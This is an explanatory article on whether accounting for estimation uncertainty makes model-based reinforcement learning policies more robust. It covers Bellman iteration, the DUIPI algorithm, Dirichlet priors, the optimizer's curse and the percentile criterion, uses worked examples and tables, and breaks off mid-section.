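# Does accounting for uncertainty make reinforcement learning policies more robust? How the comparison is made and what it shows

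## Why a plan made from limited data can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In one common form, the program builds a statistical model of its surroundings from recorded experience. It then computes the plan that would earn the most reward on average if the model were correct. With plenty of data, the model is accurate and the plan is usually good. But when data is limited, parts of the model can be badly wrong, and a plan that relies on those parts can fail.

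One family of methods tries to guard against this by estimating how reliable each part of the model is and avoiding actions whose value is poorly known. The standard approach instead picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average reward under the estimated model, and ignores how uncertain the estimate is. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, reported that a method that accounts for this uncertainty "considerably increases the robustness of the derived policies" compared to the standard approach. How far the claim holds depends on what "robust" means and on the problems and data in the tests.

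The work came out of industrial control at Siemens, where observations are often expensive and engineers cannot gather more by trying arbitrary actions on a running plant. Hans and Udluft built on *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning* (Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, 2008), which calls the risk of an inadequate policy "unacceptable in industrial environments".

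### States, actions and Q-values

Researchers in this area usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each transition between states under each action, and the reward for each transition. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future.

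In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

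Sutton and Barto leave the probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a successful search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1. A search that starts on a high battery always succeeds, and leaves the battery high 80% of the time and low otherwise. A search that starts on a low battery has a 60% chance of succeeding, which leaves the battery low, and a 40% chance of ending in a rescue, after which the battery is high again.

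To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. The usual choice is the discounted return,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less and, as long as it is below 1, keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10.

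The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following a given policy afterwards. If the Q-values of the best policy were available, choosing well would be easy: in each state, take the action with the highest one. Bellman iteration is a way of computing them. It starts with arbitrary values, say zero everywhere, and updates them in rounds:

Qₘ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Vₘ₋₁(s′)]

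Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. Vₘ₋₁(s′) is the highest Q-value in state s′ from the previous round. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the places it might lead. As Sutton and Barto explain in the chapter *Dynamic Programming*, the values converge to those of the best policy, and in practice one stops when a round changes them very little. For the robot, with γ = 0.9, the rounds go like this:

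| Round | Low battery: search | Low battery: wait | Low battery: recharge | High battery: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 4.95 |
| Limit | 14.34 | 14.73 | 15.25 | 16.95 |

After one round, waiting looks best on a low battery because recharging earns nothing immediately. By the third round, the estimates include the later value of a full battery, and recharging looks best. The best policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one.

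### A model made from counts

This calculation takes the true probabilities for granted. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and the simplest way is to count. If the records contain N(s, a) occasions on which the program took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) of them led to s′, the estimated probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

and the estimated reward is the average of the rewards on those occasions. Bellman iteration then runs on the estimates as if they were the truth. Sutton and Barto call the resulting values the certainty-equivalence estimate, for exactly that reason.

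Suppose the robot's records contain only three searches on a low battery, and all three succeeded. The chance of this is 0.6³, or about 22%. The estimated success probability is therefore 3/3, and the estimated rescue probability is zero. Even if every other number in the model is correct, searching on a low battery has an estimated value of 20 (two cans at every step, for ever), so the computed policy never recharges. This policy is calculated correctly and is optimal for the estimated MDP, but in the real office it is worth 11.25 from a low battery, compared with 15.25 for recharging.

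If one of the three searches had failed, the estimated success rate would have been 67%. That is also wrong, but the computed policy would have correctly chosen recharging, since searching is only better when its estimated success rate exceeds about 86%. Errors in a model harm the policy when they change which action ranks highest, and otherwise may have no effect.

In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) worked out how errors in the counts affect the values. An error in a reward changes the value in proportion. An error in a transition probability has a nonlinear effect, because the wrong probability applies again each time the state recurs, and this effect can become large when the discount factor is close to 1. Their analysis also treats any transition absent from the data, like the robot's rescue, as impossible, and they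 note that this adds a further bias that their formulas leave out.

The researchers measured the size of the problem using six years of records on 1.72 million customers of a mail-order clothing company. The model's 64 states summarised how recently and how often a customer had bought and at what average price. The actions were to mail a catalogue or not. The researchers split the customers into 250 groups with about 657,000 observations each, estimated a separate model from each group, and used each model to value the company's existing mailing policy. The full data gave an average value of $28.54. The 250 estimates had a standard deviation of $0.97 and a 95% interval from $26.59 to $30.49. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper on the same company, found that about 25 times as much data per group cut the standard deviation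 by only a little more than half. These are errors in valuing one fixed policy, and the errors are larger when such estimates are also used to choose the policy.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A commuter has two routes to work. She has driven the main road 200 times, and it takes 35 minutes on average, though any one trip may take 25 or 50. She has driven the back road once, in 28 minutes. Her uncertainty about tomorrow's drive on the main road is almost all environmental chance, because she knows the road well and more trips will not make the traffic more regular. Her uncertainty about the average time on the back road is estimation uncertainty, most of which would disappear if she drove that road for a few more weeks.

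Mannor and colleagues call the variation due to environmental chance internal variance and the variation due to estimation uncertainty parametric variance, and they describe an experiment that reveals each. The first experiment runs the same policy many times from the same state in a fixed model and compares the totals. The second estimates the model many times from different samples and compares the average outcomes under each estimate. Running the policy more often does not reduce the differences between those averages. The catalogue company's profit adds up over a great many customers, so chance largely cancels out, leaving mainly estimation error. For someone with a single investment portfolio, chance itself also matters.

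Estimation uncertainty is different from randomness in the environment, but it depends on it. If an engineer knows that a machine is deterministic, observing an action once in a given state shows what that action will always do there. Hans and Udluft point out that the more random the environment is, the more estimation uncertainty remains after a given number of observations.

These methods address estimation uncertainty, which creates the risk of planning for the wrong MDP. They give no reason to avoid an action whose outcomes vary widely, as long as its average outcome is well established.

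### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

The commuter may now switch to the back road because 28 is less than 35. One quick trip is weak evidence, and picking the option with the best estimate also has a systematic problem.

Mannor and colleagues show this with two actions whose true average reward is zero. Each estimate comes from n samples and is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. But the larger of the two estimates is above zero on average, so anyone who picks the action with the larger estimate and trusts that estimate will tend to overrate the action. If single rewards have a standard deviation of one, the expected excess is about 0.56/√n. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect for decision analysis in general. In their illustration, which the EA Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero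 and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

No harm comes of the choice itself in these examples, because the options are equally good. The harm comes when the poorly known options are worse than a well-known one. Suppose that 20 rarely tried actions each succeed 20% of the time, and that the records contain two tries of each. The chance that a given action succeeded both times is 0.2², or 4%. The chance that none of the 20 did so is 0.96²⁰, about 44%. So the chance that at least one of these poor actions has a perfect record is

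1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%.

Suppose there is also a familiar action that has been tried 1,000 times and succeeds 65% of the time. The standard approach passes it over whenever one of the other 20 actions looks perfect, and then succeeds only 20% of the time instead of the estimated 100%. Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the average success rate is about 40%, while always choosing the familiar action would give 65%.

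The chance of a false perfect record rises with the number of rarely tried actions, from 18% with 5 of them to 98% with 100. The number of tries matters even more. With ten tries of each of the 20 actions, the chance that any of them shows a success rate above 65% is under 2%. The usual formula for the variance of an estimated frequency, P̂(1 − P̂)/(n − 1), doesn't help when an action succeeds in both of its two tries, because it gives zero when the estimate is 100%. The estimate then appears to have no uncertainty. Hans and Udluft single out this case as a weakness of plain counting.

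In an MDP, an overestimate also spreads to earlier decisions, because Bellman iteration passes the highest value in each state back to the states before it. In a small example from Sutton and Barto, going right from the starting state ends the episode with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so going left is always a mistake. But some action in the second state will have given high rewards so far, and its estimate makes going left look better than going right. Across 10,000 runs, Q-learning, a method that learns Q-values directly from experience without a model, strongly favoured going left early in training and still chose it somewhat too often after long training.

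Mannor and colleagues propose choosing the policy with one part of the data and estimating its value with the other. This gives a fair estimate of how well the policy will perform, but it does not lead to a better choice of policy. They say they have no solution to that problem and doubt that a general one exists, because the data lack the necessary information.

A program that can keep experimenting will try the overrated action, get poor results and lower its estimate. It can even help to seek out poorly known actions, and in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Schneegass, Hans and Udluft also use the same uncertainty estimates for this purpose, with the sign reversed. When the data set is fixed and the next trial is on a real turbine, the program can't correct its estimate before the action is tried on the turbine.

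Industrial records are prone to this kind of error because operators keep a plant where it already runs well, so the data are dense there and thin at the edges. Schneegass and colleagues observe that most states at the edge are undesirable, but a few will have given a high reward by luck, and a policy that maximises the estimated return tends to favour them. They reproduced the effect in a simulated archery task, where a lucky hit from a rarely tried aiming point at the edge of the target can lead the program to choose that point. A moderate amount of caution raised the average score. They expected the thinly explored region to grow with the number of variables that describe a state.

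## How estimation uncertainty is computed and used in planning

The standard approach uses the estimated hit rate without accounting for how few shots it is based on, so a lucky hit from the edge of the archery target can mislead it. Uncertainty propagation assigns a standard deviation to every estimated probability and reward, then uses these to compute a standard deviation for every Q-value. Schneegass and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2008. In 2009, Hans and Udluft published a much faster version, DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty-incorporating policy iteration), which researchers still use.

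DUIPI starts by estimating the transition probabilities and rewards together with their variances. It then repeats three operations in rounds. It updates the Q-values, updates their variances, and shifts the policy in each state towards the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξ σQ(s, a)

where σQ is the standard deviation of the Q-value and ξ is the caution weight, a number that the user sets. The rounds stop when another one would change almost nothing. With ξ = 0, the variances have no influence and the result is the standard approach.

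### Estimates and their variances

The variance of an estimated reward is the variance of the observed rewards divided by n − 1, where n is the number of times the transition occurred.

For a transition probability there are two common estimators. The frequentist one uses the observed frequency P̂ with the variance P̂(1 − P̂)/(n − 1), where n counts the tries of the action. The Bayesian one starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the user believes before seeing any data. Hans and Udluft use a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a fictitious count α to every possible outcome. If an outcome then has a count of c out of a total of N, with the fictitious counts included, its estimate and variance are

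P̂ = c / N  and  (σP̂)² = c(N − c) / [N²(N + 1)]

Suppose an action either hits, for a reward of 1, or misses, for a reward of 0, and α is 0.5 for each outcome. After two hits in two tries, adding α to the observed counts gives 2.5 for hits and 0.5 for misses. The estimated hit rate is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Its variance is (2.5 × 0.5)/(9 × 4), so its standard deviation is 0.19. The table compares this action with a familiar one that has hit 50 times in 100 tries. The last two columns use the Dirichlet estimates.

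| Record | Frequentist estimate | Dirichlet estimate | Value at ξ = 2 | Value at ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hits in 2 tries | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 50 hits in 100 tries | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The estimators agree about the familiar action but differ on the rarely tried one, which succeeded in both of its tries. The frequentist formula gives that action zero uncertainty, so no caution weight ξ would lower its value. With the Dirichlet prior, it still has the higher value at ξ = 2 but the lower value at ξ = 3, and the switch comes at about 2.4. Two successes are some evidence that the action is good, and a larger ξ means that more evidence is needed to prefer it.

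The choice of prior also affects the result. With α = 1, the rarely tried action has an estimate of 0.75 and already loses at ξ = 2, with a value of 0.36 against 0.40. The prior has a stronger effect in larger problems, because it treats every state as a possible outcome of every action. With 100 states and α = 1, a transition that occurred in two out of two tries gets an estimated probability of 3/102, about 3%, and the other 97% goes to states that the action has never led to. Setting α = 0 gives the frequentist estimate again, with its overconfidence. Hans and Udluft therefore recommend α = m/S, where S is the number of states and m is the number of different states that an action typically leads to. If m is 2, the same two observations give an estimate of about 51%, and 100 out of 100 give 98%.

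Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose the Dirichlet version of DUIPI because it performed better in their tests. However, its prior supplies estimates even for untried actions, so Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, had to add a rule to stop the policy from choosing them.

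### From errors in the model to errors in the Q-values

The next step is first-order error propagation, which laboratories use to find the error of a quantity calculated from measurements. Suppose a room measures 5 by 4 metres and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. An error in the length changes the area by 4 times as much, and an error in the width changes it by 5 times as much. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the area is (4 × 0.1)² + (5 × 0.1)² = 0.41, and its standard deviation is 0.64 square metres. The general rule is to multiply each input's standard deviation by the slope of the result with respect to that input, square the products and add them to get the variance.

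In the Bellman update, the result is a Q-value, and the inputs are the estimated probabilities, the estimated rewards and the values of the next states. Applying the rule gives the DUIPI update:

(σQₘ(s, a))² = Σₛ′ [γ P̂(s′ | s, a)]² (σVₘ₋₁(s′))²
 + Σₛ′ [R̂(s, a, s′) + γ Vₘ₋₁(s′)]² (σP̂(s′ | s, a))²
 + Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, a)]² (σR̂(s, a, s′))²

The first line is the uncertainty that an action inherits from the states it may lead to, so poor knowledge of one state also affects decisions several steps earlier. The second line comes from errors in the transition probabilities. Each error is multiplied by the reward for the transition plus the discounted value of the next state. If that sum is 100, the same uncertainty about the probability adds 100 times as much standard deviation as it would if the sum were 1. The third line comes from errors in the rewards, which matter more for likely transitions.

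In the hit-or-miss example there are no later states and the rewards are known, so only the middle line remains. Its single non-zero term is 1² × 0.19², so the Q-value has the same standard deviation as the hit rate, 0.19.

Environmental chance has no term of its own, so σQ shrinks to zero as the data grow without limit.

### Choosing actions by Q − ξσ

Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, gives an example of two actions with expected returns of 5 and 4.5. The first action is also more uncertain. At ξ = 1, the values become 3.3 and 3.6, so the second action ranks higher.

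If a Q-value follows a normal distribution, the true value exceeds Q − ξσ with a probability of about 84% at ξ = 1 and 97.7% at ξ = 2. Maximising Q − ξσ means maximising a low quantile of the possible values instead of their mean. A negative ξ encourages exploration by favouring actions whose values are more uncertain. Galesloot and colleagues treat ξ as an adjustable setting rather than deriving it from a desired probability, and used values from 0.05 to 1 across four test problems. At ξ = 0.05, the nominal probability is only 52%.

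In the earlier example, 20 poor actions were each tried twice, and a familiar action succeeds 65% of the time. With a prior of 0.5 per outcome and ξ = 1, a poor action that succeeded on both tries is valued at 0.65 and the familiar action at 0.63, so the policy still chooses the lucky action. At ξ = 2 the values are 0.46 and 0.62, so the policy chooses the familiar action, and the average success rate rises from about 40% to 65%.

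Subtracting the uncertainty once is enough when there is only one decision to make. Schneegass and colleagues point out that, for a sequence of decisions, it is inconsistent to run ordinary Bellman iteration to the end, compute σQ for the resulting policy, and only then pick the action with the highest Q − ξσ in each state. The Q-values and their uncertainties belong to the old policy, so they describe what happens if the program deviates from that policy once and then always follows it.

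Suppose a program can stop now for a certain reward of 6 or move on to a second state. There it can take a certain 8 or gamble on an action with an estimated value of 10 and a standard deviation of 6. Ignoring discounting, a program using the standard approach moves on and gambles. If the standard deviation is subtracted only once, after the iteration, with ξ = 1, moving on is valued at 10 − 6 = 4, so the program stops and collects 6. But a cautious program would take the certain 8 in the second state, which makes moving on the better choice. Finding this policy requires subtracting in every round of the iteration, so that each round's Q-values and variances describe that round's cautious policy.

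### Why cautious policies mix actions

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it picks one action in each state. Once uncertainty influences the choice of action, a deterministic policy may keep changing and never converge. Hans and Udluft describe how this can happen when two actions have similar values, and a small example with γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1 illustrates it.

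A program can leave a state for a final reward of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, or stay and collect 0.96 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Leaving has a cautious value of 10 − 1 = 9.00. If the current policy is to leave, staying for one extra step has a Q-value of 0.96 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.96 and a standard deviation of 0.95, so its cautious value is 9.01 and the policy switches to staying. The Q-value of staying is then calculated assuming that the program also stays at every later step, and over the following rounds it falls to 9.60. DUIPI's standard deviation falls to 0.69, so the cautious value of staying ends at 8.91. This is below the 9.00 for leaving, so the policy switches back and the cycle repeats.

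The full version of uncertainty propagation, which tracks correlations, has another source of oscillation. The reward estimate for the policy's current action enters that action's Q-value twice, once directly and once through the value of later visits, which tends to make the action look more uncertain than its alternatives. When the policy switches to another action, the same effect then applies to that one. DUIPI avoids this problem because it ignores these correlations.

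Both versions solve this by changing the policy gradually. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In round m, the algorithm adds 1/m to the probability of the action with the highest Q − ξσ, up to a maximum of 1, and scales the others down so the total stays 1. The steps shrink each round, so if two actions keep alternating as the highest, they end up sharing the probability.

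Schneegass and colleagues argue that a cautious policy should mix actions anyway, for the same reason that investors diversify. If two equally good actions each have a standard deviation of 2 and their errors are independent, choosing each half the time gives a standard deviation of 1.41. In a later book chapter, Schneegass and colleagues computed policies for a problem with two states, two actions and only 10 observations:

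| ξ | State 1: chance of action 1 | State 2: chance of action 1 | Estimated performance at the chosen quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.66 |

At ξ = 4 the policy chooses between the actions with nearly equal probability in both states. When no action is well known, extreme caution therefore means spreading the risk across actions rather than sticking to one safe action.

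Schneegass and colleagues prove that the Q-values and their covariances converge when the uncertainty is computed alongside ordinary Bellman iteration and doesn't influence the policy. For the cautious version, which updates the policy gradually, they give an argument based on the shrinking steps, not a full proof. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy can reach any mixture from any starting point. For the same reason, shrinking steps alone don't rule out a slow drift that never ends.

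### Sampling whole models

Error propagation is a shortcut. A more direct way to find the uncertainty of a Q-value is Monte Carlo sampling, which Hans sets out as follows:

1. Compute a policy for the average model, whose probabilities are the Dirichlet estimates.
2. Draw many complete models at random from the Dirichlet distributions.
3. Calculate the Q-values of that one policy in every sampled model.
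4. Take the mean and standard deviation of each Q-value across the models.

The sampled models should share a common policy, because if each had its own best policy, the spread of the Q-values would reflect differences between policies as well as between models. For cautious planning, the algorithm updates the Q-values in all the sampled models together and, in each round, picks the action whose mean Q-value minus ξ standard deviations is highest.

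Hans demonstrates this with a three-state MDP. In state 1, action 1 stays there and earns a guaranteed 0.1, while action 2 earns nothing and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In states 2 and 3, action 2 returns to state 1 for no reward. Action 1 either moves to the other of these two states and earns 2, or stays put and loses 2.1, with equal probability. This gamble loses 0.05 on average, so the best policy is to stay in state 1 and return there from states 2 and 3.

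The program has 13 observations, including four gambles in state 3, three of which succeeded, and two in state 2, one of which succeeded. With a prior of 0.5 per outcome, the standard approach leaves state 1 and gambles in both of the other states. Hans then drew 1,000 models to measure the uncertainty of this policy's Q-values, and ran the cautious version with ξ = 1. Standard deviations are in brackets.

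| State and action | Standard policy, average model | Standard policy, sampled models | Cautious policy, sampled models | Cautious value (Q − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 2.53 | 1.21 (5.28) | 0.99 (0.56) | **0.43** |
| State 1, leave | **2.65** | 1.23 (5.71) | 1.04 (0.72) | 0.32 |
| State 2, gamble | **2.63** | 1.05 (6.76) | 1.05 (1.26) | −0.21 |
| State 2, return | 2.51 | 1.17 (5.41) | 0.97 (0.66) | **0.31** |
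| State 3, gamble | **3.36** | 1.72 (6.18) | 1.60 (1.34) | 0.26 |
| State 3, return | 2.51 | 1.15 (5.42) | 1.00 (0.70) | **0.30** |

Bold figures mark the chosen actions. In state 1, leaving has the higher mean under both policies. Under the cautious policy, its mean is 0.05 higher than that of staying, but its standard deviation is 0.16 higher, so subtracting the uncertainty changes the choice to staying. The cautious policy also returns from states 2 and 3, although the margin in state 3 is only 0.04. It matches the best policy for the real MDP in all three states. Hans chose the observations to illustrate the method, so the example shows how it works but not how often it helps.

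The standard deviations in state 1 fall from more than 5 to less than 1 because the policy no longer takes risks later on. Subtracting the standard deviation only once, after planning, would have used the larger figures. The actions would have been the same here, but the cautious value of staying in state 1 would have been 1.21 − 5.28 = −4.07 instead of 0.43. Anyone who used that value to decide whether the policy was fit for use would have rejected a good policy.

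The table also shows that the average model can give misleading Q-values. Leaving state 1 has a value of 2.65 under the average model, but the average over the sampled models is 1.23. With 1,000 samples and a standard deviation of 5.71, the sampling error is only about 0.18, too small to explain the gap. The gap arises because Q-values depend nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, and the average of a nonlinear function differs from the function of the average. Sampling gives the correct average, but DUIPI and the full covariance method both work from the average model and would start from 2.65.

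### Accuracy and running time

Sampling approaches the exact distribution of the Q-values as the number of models grows, if the prior is right. It requires one complete calculation per model.

The full covariance method of Schneegass and colleagues needs no samples. It places all the Q-values, probabilities and rewards in one long list and keeps a matrix C of the covariances between them, which record how far errors in one quantity go together with errors in another. In each round it computes

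C ← D C Dᵀ

where D contains the slopes of the updated quantities with respect to the old ones. DUIPI keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, which holds the variances, and treats everything else as zero.

With S states and A actions, the work per round grows as S²A for DUIPI, the same as for ordinary Bellman iteration, and as (SA)^2.376 for the full matrix. Hans and Udluft timed DUIPI and the full-matrix method on a single processor core, using Wet-Chicken, a test problem in which a canoeist paddles on a river grid.

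| River size | States | Full covariance matrix | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 25 | 5.61 s | 0.002 s |
| 10×10 | 100 | about 1,100 s | 0.034 s |
| 20×20 | 400 | too large to run | 1.61 s |

On the 10×10 river, DUIPI was about 32,000 times faster than the full-matrix method. The growth formulas account for a factor of only about 50, so most of the difference comes from computing time that they leave out. Hans and Udluft do not time sampling, but if each sampled model took as long as one DUIPI run, 1,000 models on this river would take about half a minute, far less than the full-matrix method. DUIPI's main advantage over sampling would then be in large problems, or when the program has to replan after every new observation. Galesloot and colleagues applied DUIPI to a simplified Pac-Man game with 117,649 states.

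### What the approximations leave out

DUIPI treats the Bellman update as linear around the estimates, ignores correlations, and assumes that Q-values follow a normal distribution for its probability guarantee. The three-state example shows that linearisation can cause errors when data are very scarce. Using the full covariance matrix accounts for correlations but still relies on linearisation.

Ignoring correlations can make the uncertainty far too small. In the example of leaving or staying, the estimated reward for staying has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the estimate is 0.3 too high, that error recurs at every step, and the discounted sum is too high by 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The full matrix gives a standard deviation of 3, but DUIPI gives only 0.69 because it treats the errors in different rounds as independent, so they can partly cancel.

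Something similar happens when an action may lead to several states. Suppose it leads to one of two states with equal probability, and each state's value has a standard deviation of 2. With γ = 0.9, DUIPI's inherited term is 1.27, which is right if the two errors are independent. If both values depend on the same poorly known action further on, the errors are the same and the right answer is 1.8. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) uses a recursion that gives an upper bound on the variance, and its inherited term would be 1.8 in either case. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives a recursion that gives the exact variance, and adapts it approximately to neural networks. The exact result requires that the errors for different actions are independent and that no state occurs twice in an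 episode. The staying example breaks the second condition.

DUIPI can also overestimate uncertainty. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to one, so if one estimate is too high, another must be too low, but DUIPI does not account for this. If every reward in the hit-or-miss example were 10 points higher, so that a hit earned 11 and a miss 10, it would not change which action is better or how well that is known. But DUIPI's standard deviation for the rarely tried action would rise from 0.19 to 2.77, and at ξ = 2 the familiar action would now score higher, 9.0 to 5.3. The same ξ can therefore produce very different amounts of caution in two problems that differ only by a constant added to every reward.

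Hans and Udluft argue that correlations are small in many problems because different actions seldom lead to the same states. The book chapter by Schneegass and colleagues includes a case where this doesn't hold. In RiverSwim, a chain of six states, swimming with the current to one end earns a small reward and swimming against it to the other end earns a very large one. Swimming against the current often leaves the swimmer in place. The researchers used a negative ξ to make the program explore. Over 5,000 steps, the full-matrix method collected 2.59 million points and DUIPI collected 0.62 million. DUIPI underestimated the uncertainty about the upstream end, so it often ended up collecting the small reward instead. In a maze with 18 states and four actions, DUIPI did about as well as the full-matrix method, scoring 554 points against 521.

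Scholl et al. and Galesloot et al. both cite these results to justify using DUIPI on larger problems, but two examples are limited evidence for that choice. The two problems differ in structure as well as size, and a large problem can also have actions that share outcomes or return to the same state. Both tests measured exploration, and an error that stops a program from exploring may not do the same harm to a program that acts cautiously.

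The nominal probability assumes a normal distribution, so it can be inaccurate when the distribution is skewed. After two hits in two tries, the distribution of the hit rate has a peak near 1 and a long tail towards 0. The cautious value at ξ = 2 is 0.46, and the chance that the true rate lies below it is about 6%, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution. The 6% also depends on the prior. The 20 poor actions have a true hit rate of 20%, so a lower limit of 0.46 is too high whenever one of them hits on both tries.

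## How robustness is defined and estimated

Suppose engineers want to know which of two turbine policies is more robust, one from the standard approach or one that maximises Q − ξσ. They have to score policies many times and look at the spread of the scores. The meaning of the spread depends on what they let vary between scores.

### What varies between scores

Let ρ(π, M) be the expected return of policy π in the MDP M. Let M* be the true MDP, D a data set, and F(D) the policy that a method computes from D. The posterior is the distribution over possible MDPs given by combining the prior with D.

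| What varies | Score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The data set | ρ(F(D), M*), for new data sets D from M* | How often does this method produce a bad policy on this problem? |
| The true model | ρ(π, M), for models M from the posterior | Given the data in hand, how bad could this policy turn out to be? |
| Chance within an episode | R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, for one π in M* | How much do results differ from one run of this policy to the next? |
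| The environment after training | ρ(π, M′), for altered versions M′ of the nominal environment | Does this policy still work when conditions change? |

Suppose a researcher redraws the data many times in the earlier example of 20 poor actions and a familiar one. The standard approach then has a success rate of 20% in about 56% of the data sets and 65% in the rest. Suppose instead that the researcher keeps one data set, in which a poor action succeeded on both tries, and varies the model. That action's success rate averages 83% across the models, so a policy that chooses it looks good even though it is bad in the true MDP. Single attempts also succeed or fail by chance under any policy. If wear cut the familiar action's success rate to 50% after training, every policy that relied on it would lose 15 percentage points.

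Uncertainty propagation addresses estimation uncertainty, so scores that vary the data set or the model test it most directly. A changed environment is a separate problem, for which planners often optimise against the worst model in a set. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) uses "robust" only for such worst-case methods and "risk-sensitive" for methods that weigh outcomes by their probability. Under these definitions, a policy that maximises Q − ξσ is risk-sensitive towards estimation uncertainty, although Hans and Udluft call it robust.

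Neural networks add another source of variation, the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order in which training uses the data. If an experimenter changes only the seed and keeps the same data set, the spread of scores shows how erratic the training is, but not how a different data set would have changed the policy.

### The percentile criterion

A cautious planner wants the highest return that she can promise from the data in hand. Delage and Mannor formulated this aim as the percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), and returned to it in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). The planner looks for the policy π that allows the largest number y for which

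P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

The data set D is fixed, and the probability is over models M drawn from the posterior. With δ = 0.05, the policy earns at least y in 95% of the models, weighted by their plausibility. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that δ = 0.5 would maximise the median return and δ = 0 the worst possible return. They add that even a low y is useful, because it gives the people responsible a reason to collect more data or choose another approach before they use the policy.

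The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Delage and Mannor showed the general problem to be NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it. Subtracting ξσ is one approximation, and for normally distributed Q-values, δ = 0.05 corresponds to ξ = 1.64. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) derives an update of the same form for transition probabilities with a normal posterior. At every step, this update subtracts a multiple of a standard deviation that covers only the next transition.

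A guarantee about one starting state is easier to meet than one that must hold for all states at once. Schneegass and colleagues guarantee each Q-value separately, with a probability of 97.7% at ξ = 2. If a problem had 100 states with independent errors, the chance that all 100 limits hold would be only about 10%. Lobo and colleagues obtain a joint guarantee by dividing δ by the number of states. With δ = 0.05 and 100 states, this raises the multiple in their update from 1.64 to 3.29. The percentile criterion concerns only the return from the starting state, so the resulting policy can be more cautious than the criterion requires.

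A tighter bound can raise the promised return without any change in the policy. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with a single action, so only one policy exists. The action has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the last is unlikely given the data. They compute a promised return with 80% confidence by taking the worst return over a set of plausible models. One shape of set gives 0.16 and another gives −0.06. The exact limit is about 0.15, so −0.06 is a loose bound on the same policy. Their main comparisons between methods use promised returns, and they attribute the improvement partly to better policies and partly to tighter bounds.

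Lobo and colleagues separate these effects by scoring every policy in the same way. They build a posterior from one data set and draw two collections of models from it. They compute policies from random 80% samples of one collection and score each policy by a low quantile of its expected return over the other. This tests the percentile criterion directly, but because both collections come from the same posterior, the test cannot detect a bad prior. Schneegass and colleagues also kept the data fixed and sampled models when they checked their method on problems with one or two states. Their method came close to the best achievable guarantee when "equipped with the correct priors".

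### When a guarantee and a test agree

Most experiments turn this around. The researcher builds a simulator, which serves as the true MDP, generates many data sets from it, computes a policy from each and scores the policies in the simulator. Hans and Udluft's histograms of 2009 come from such an experiment. Behzadian and colleagues write the matching criterion as

P( ρ(F(D), M*) ≥ G(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

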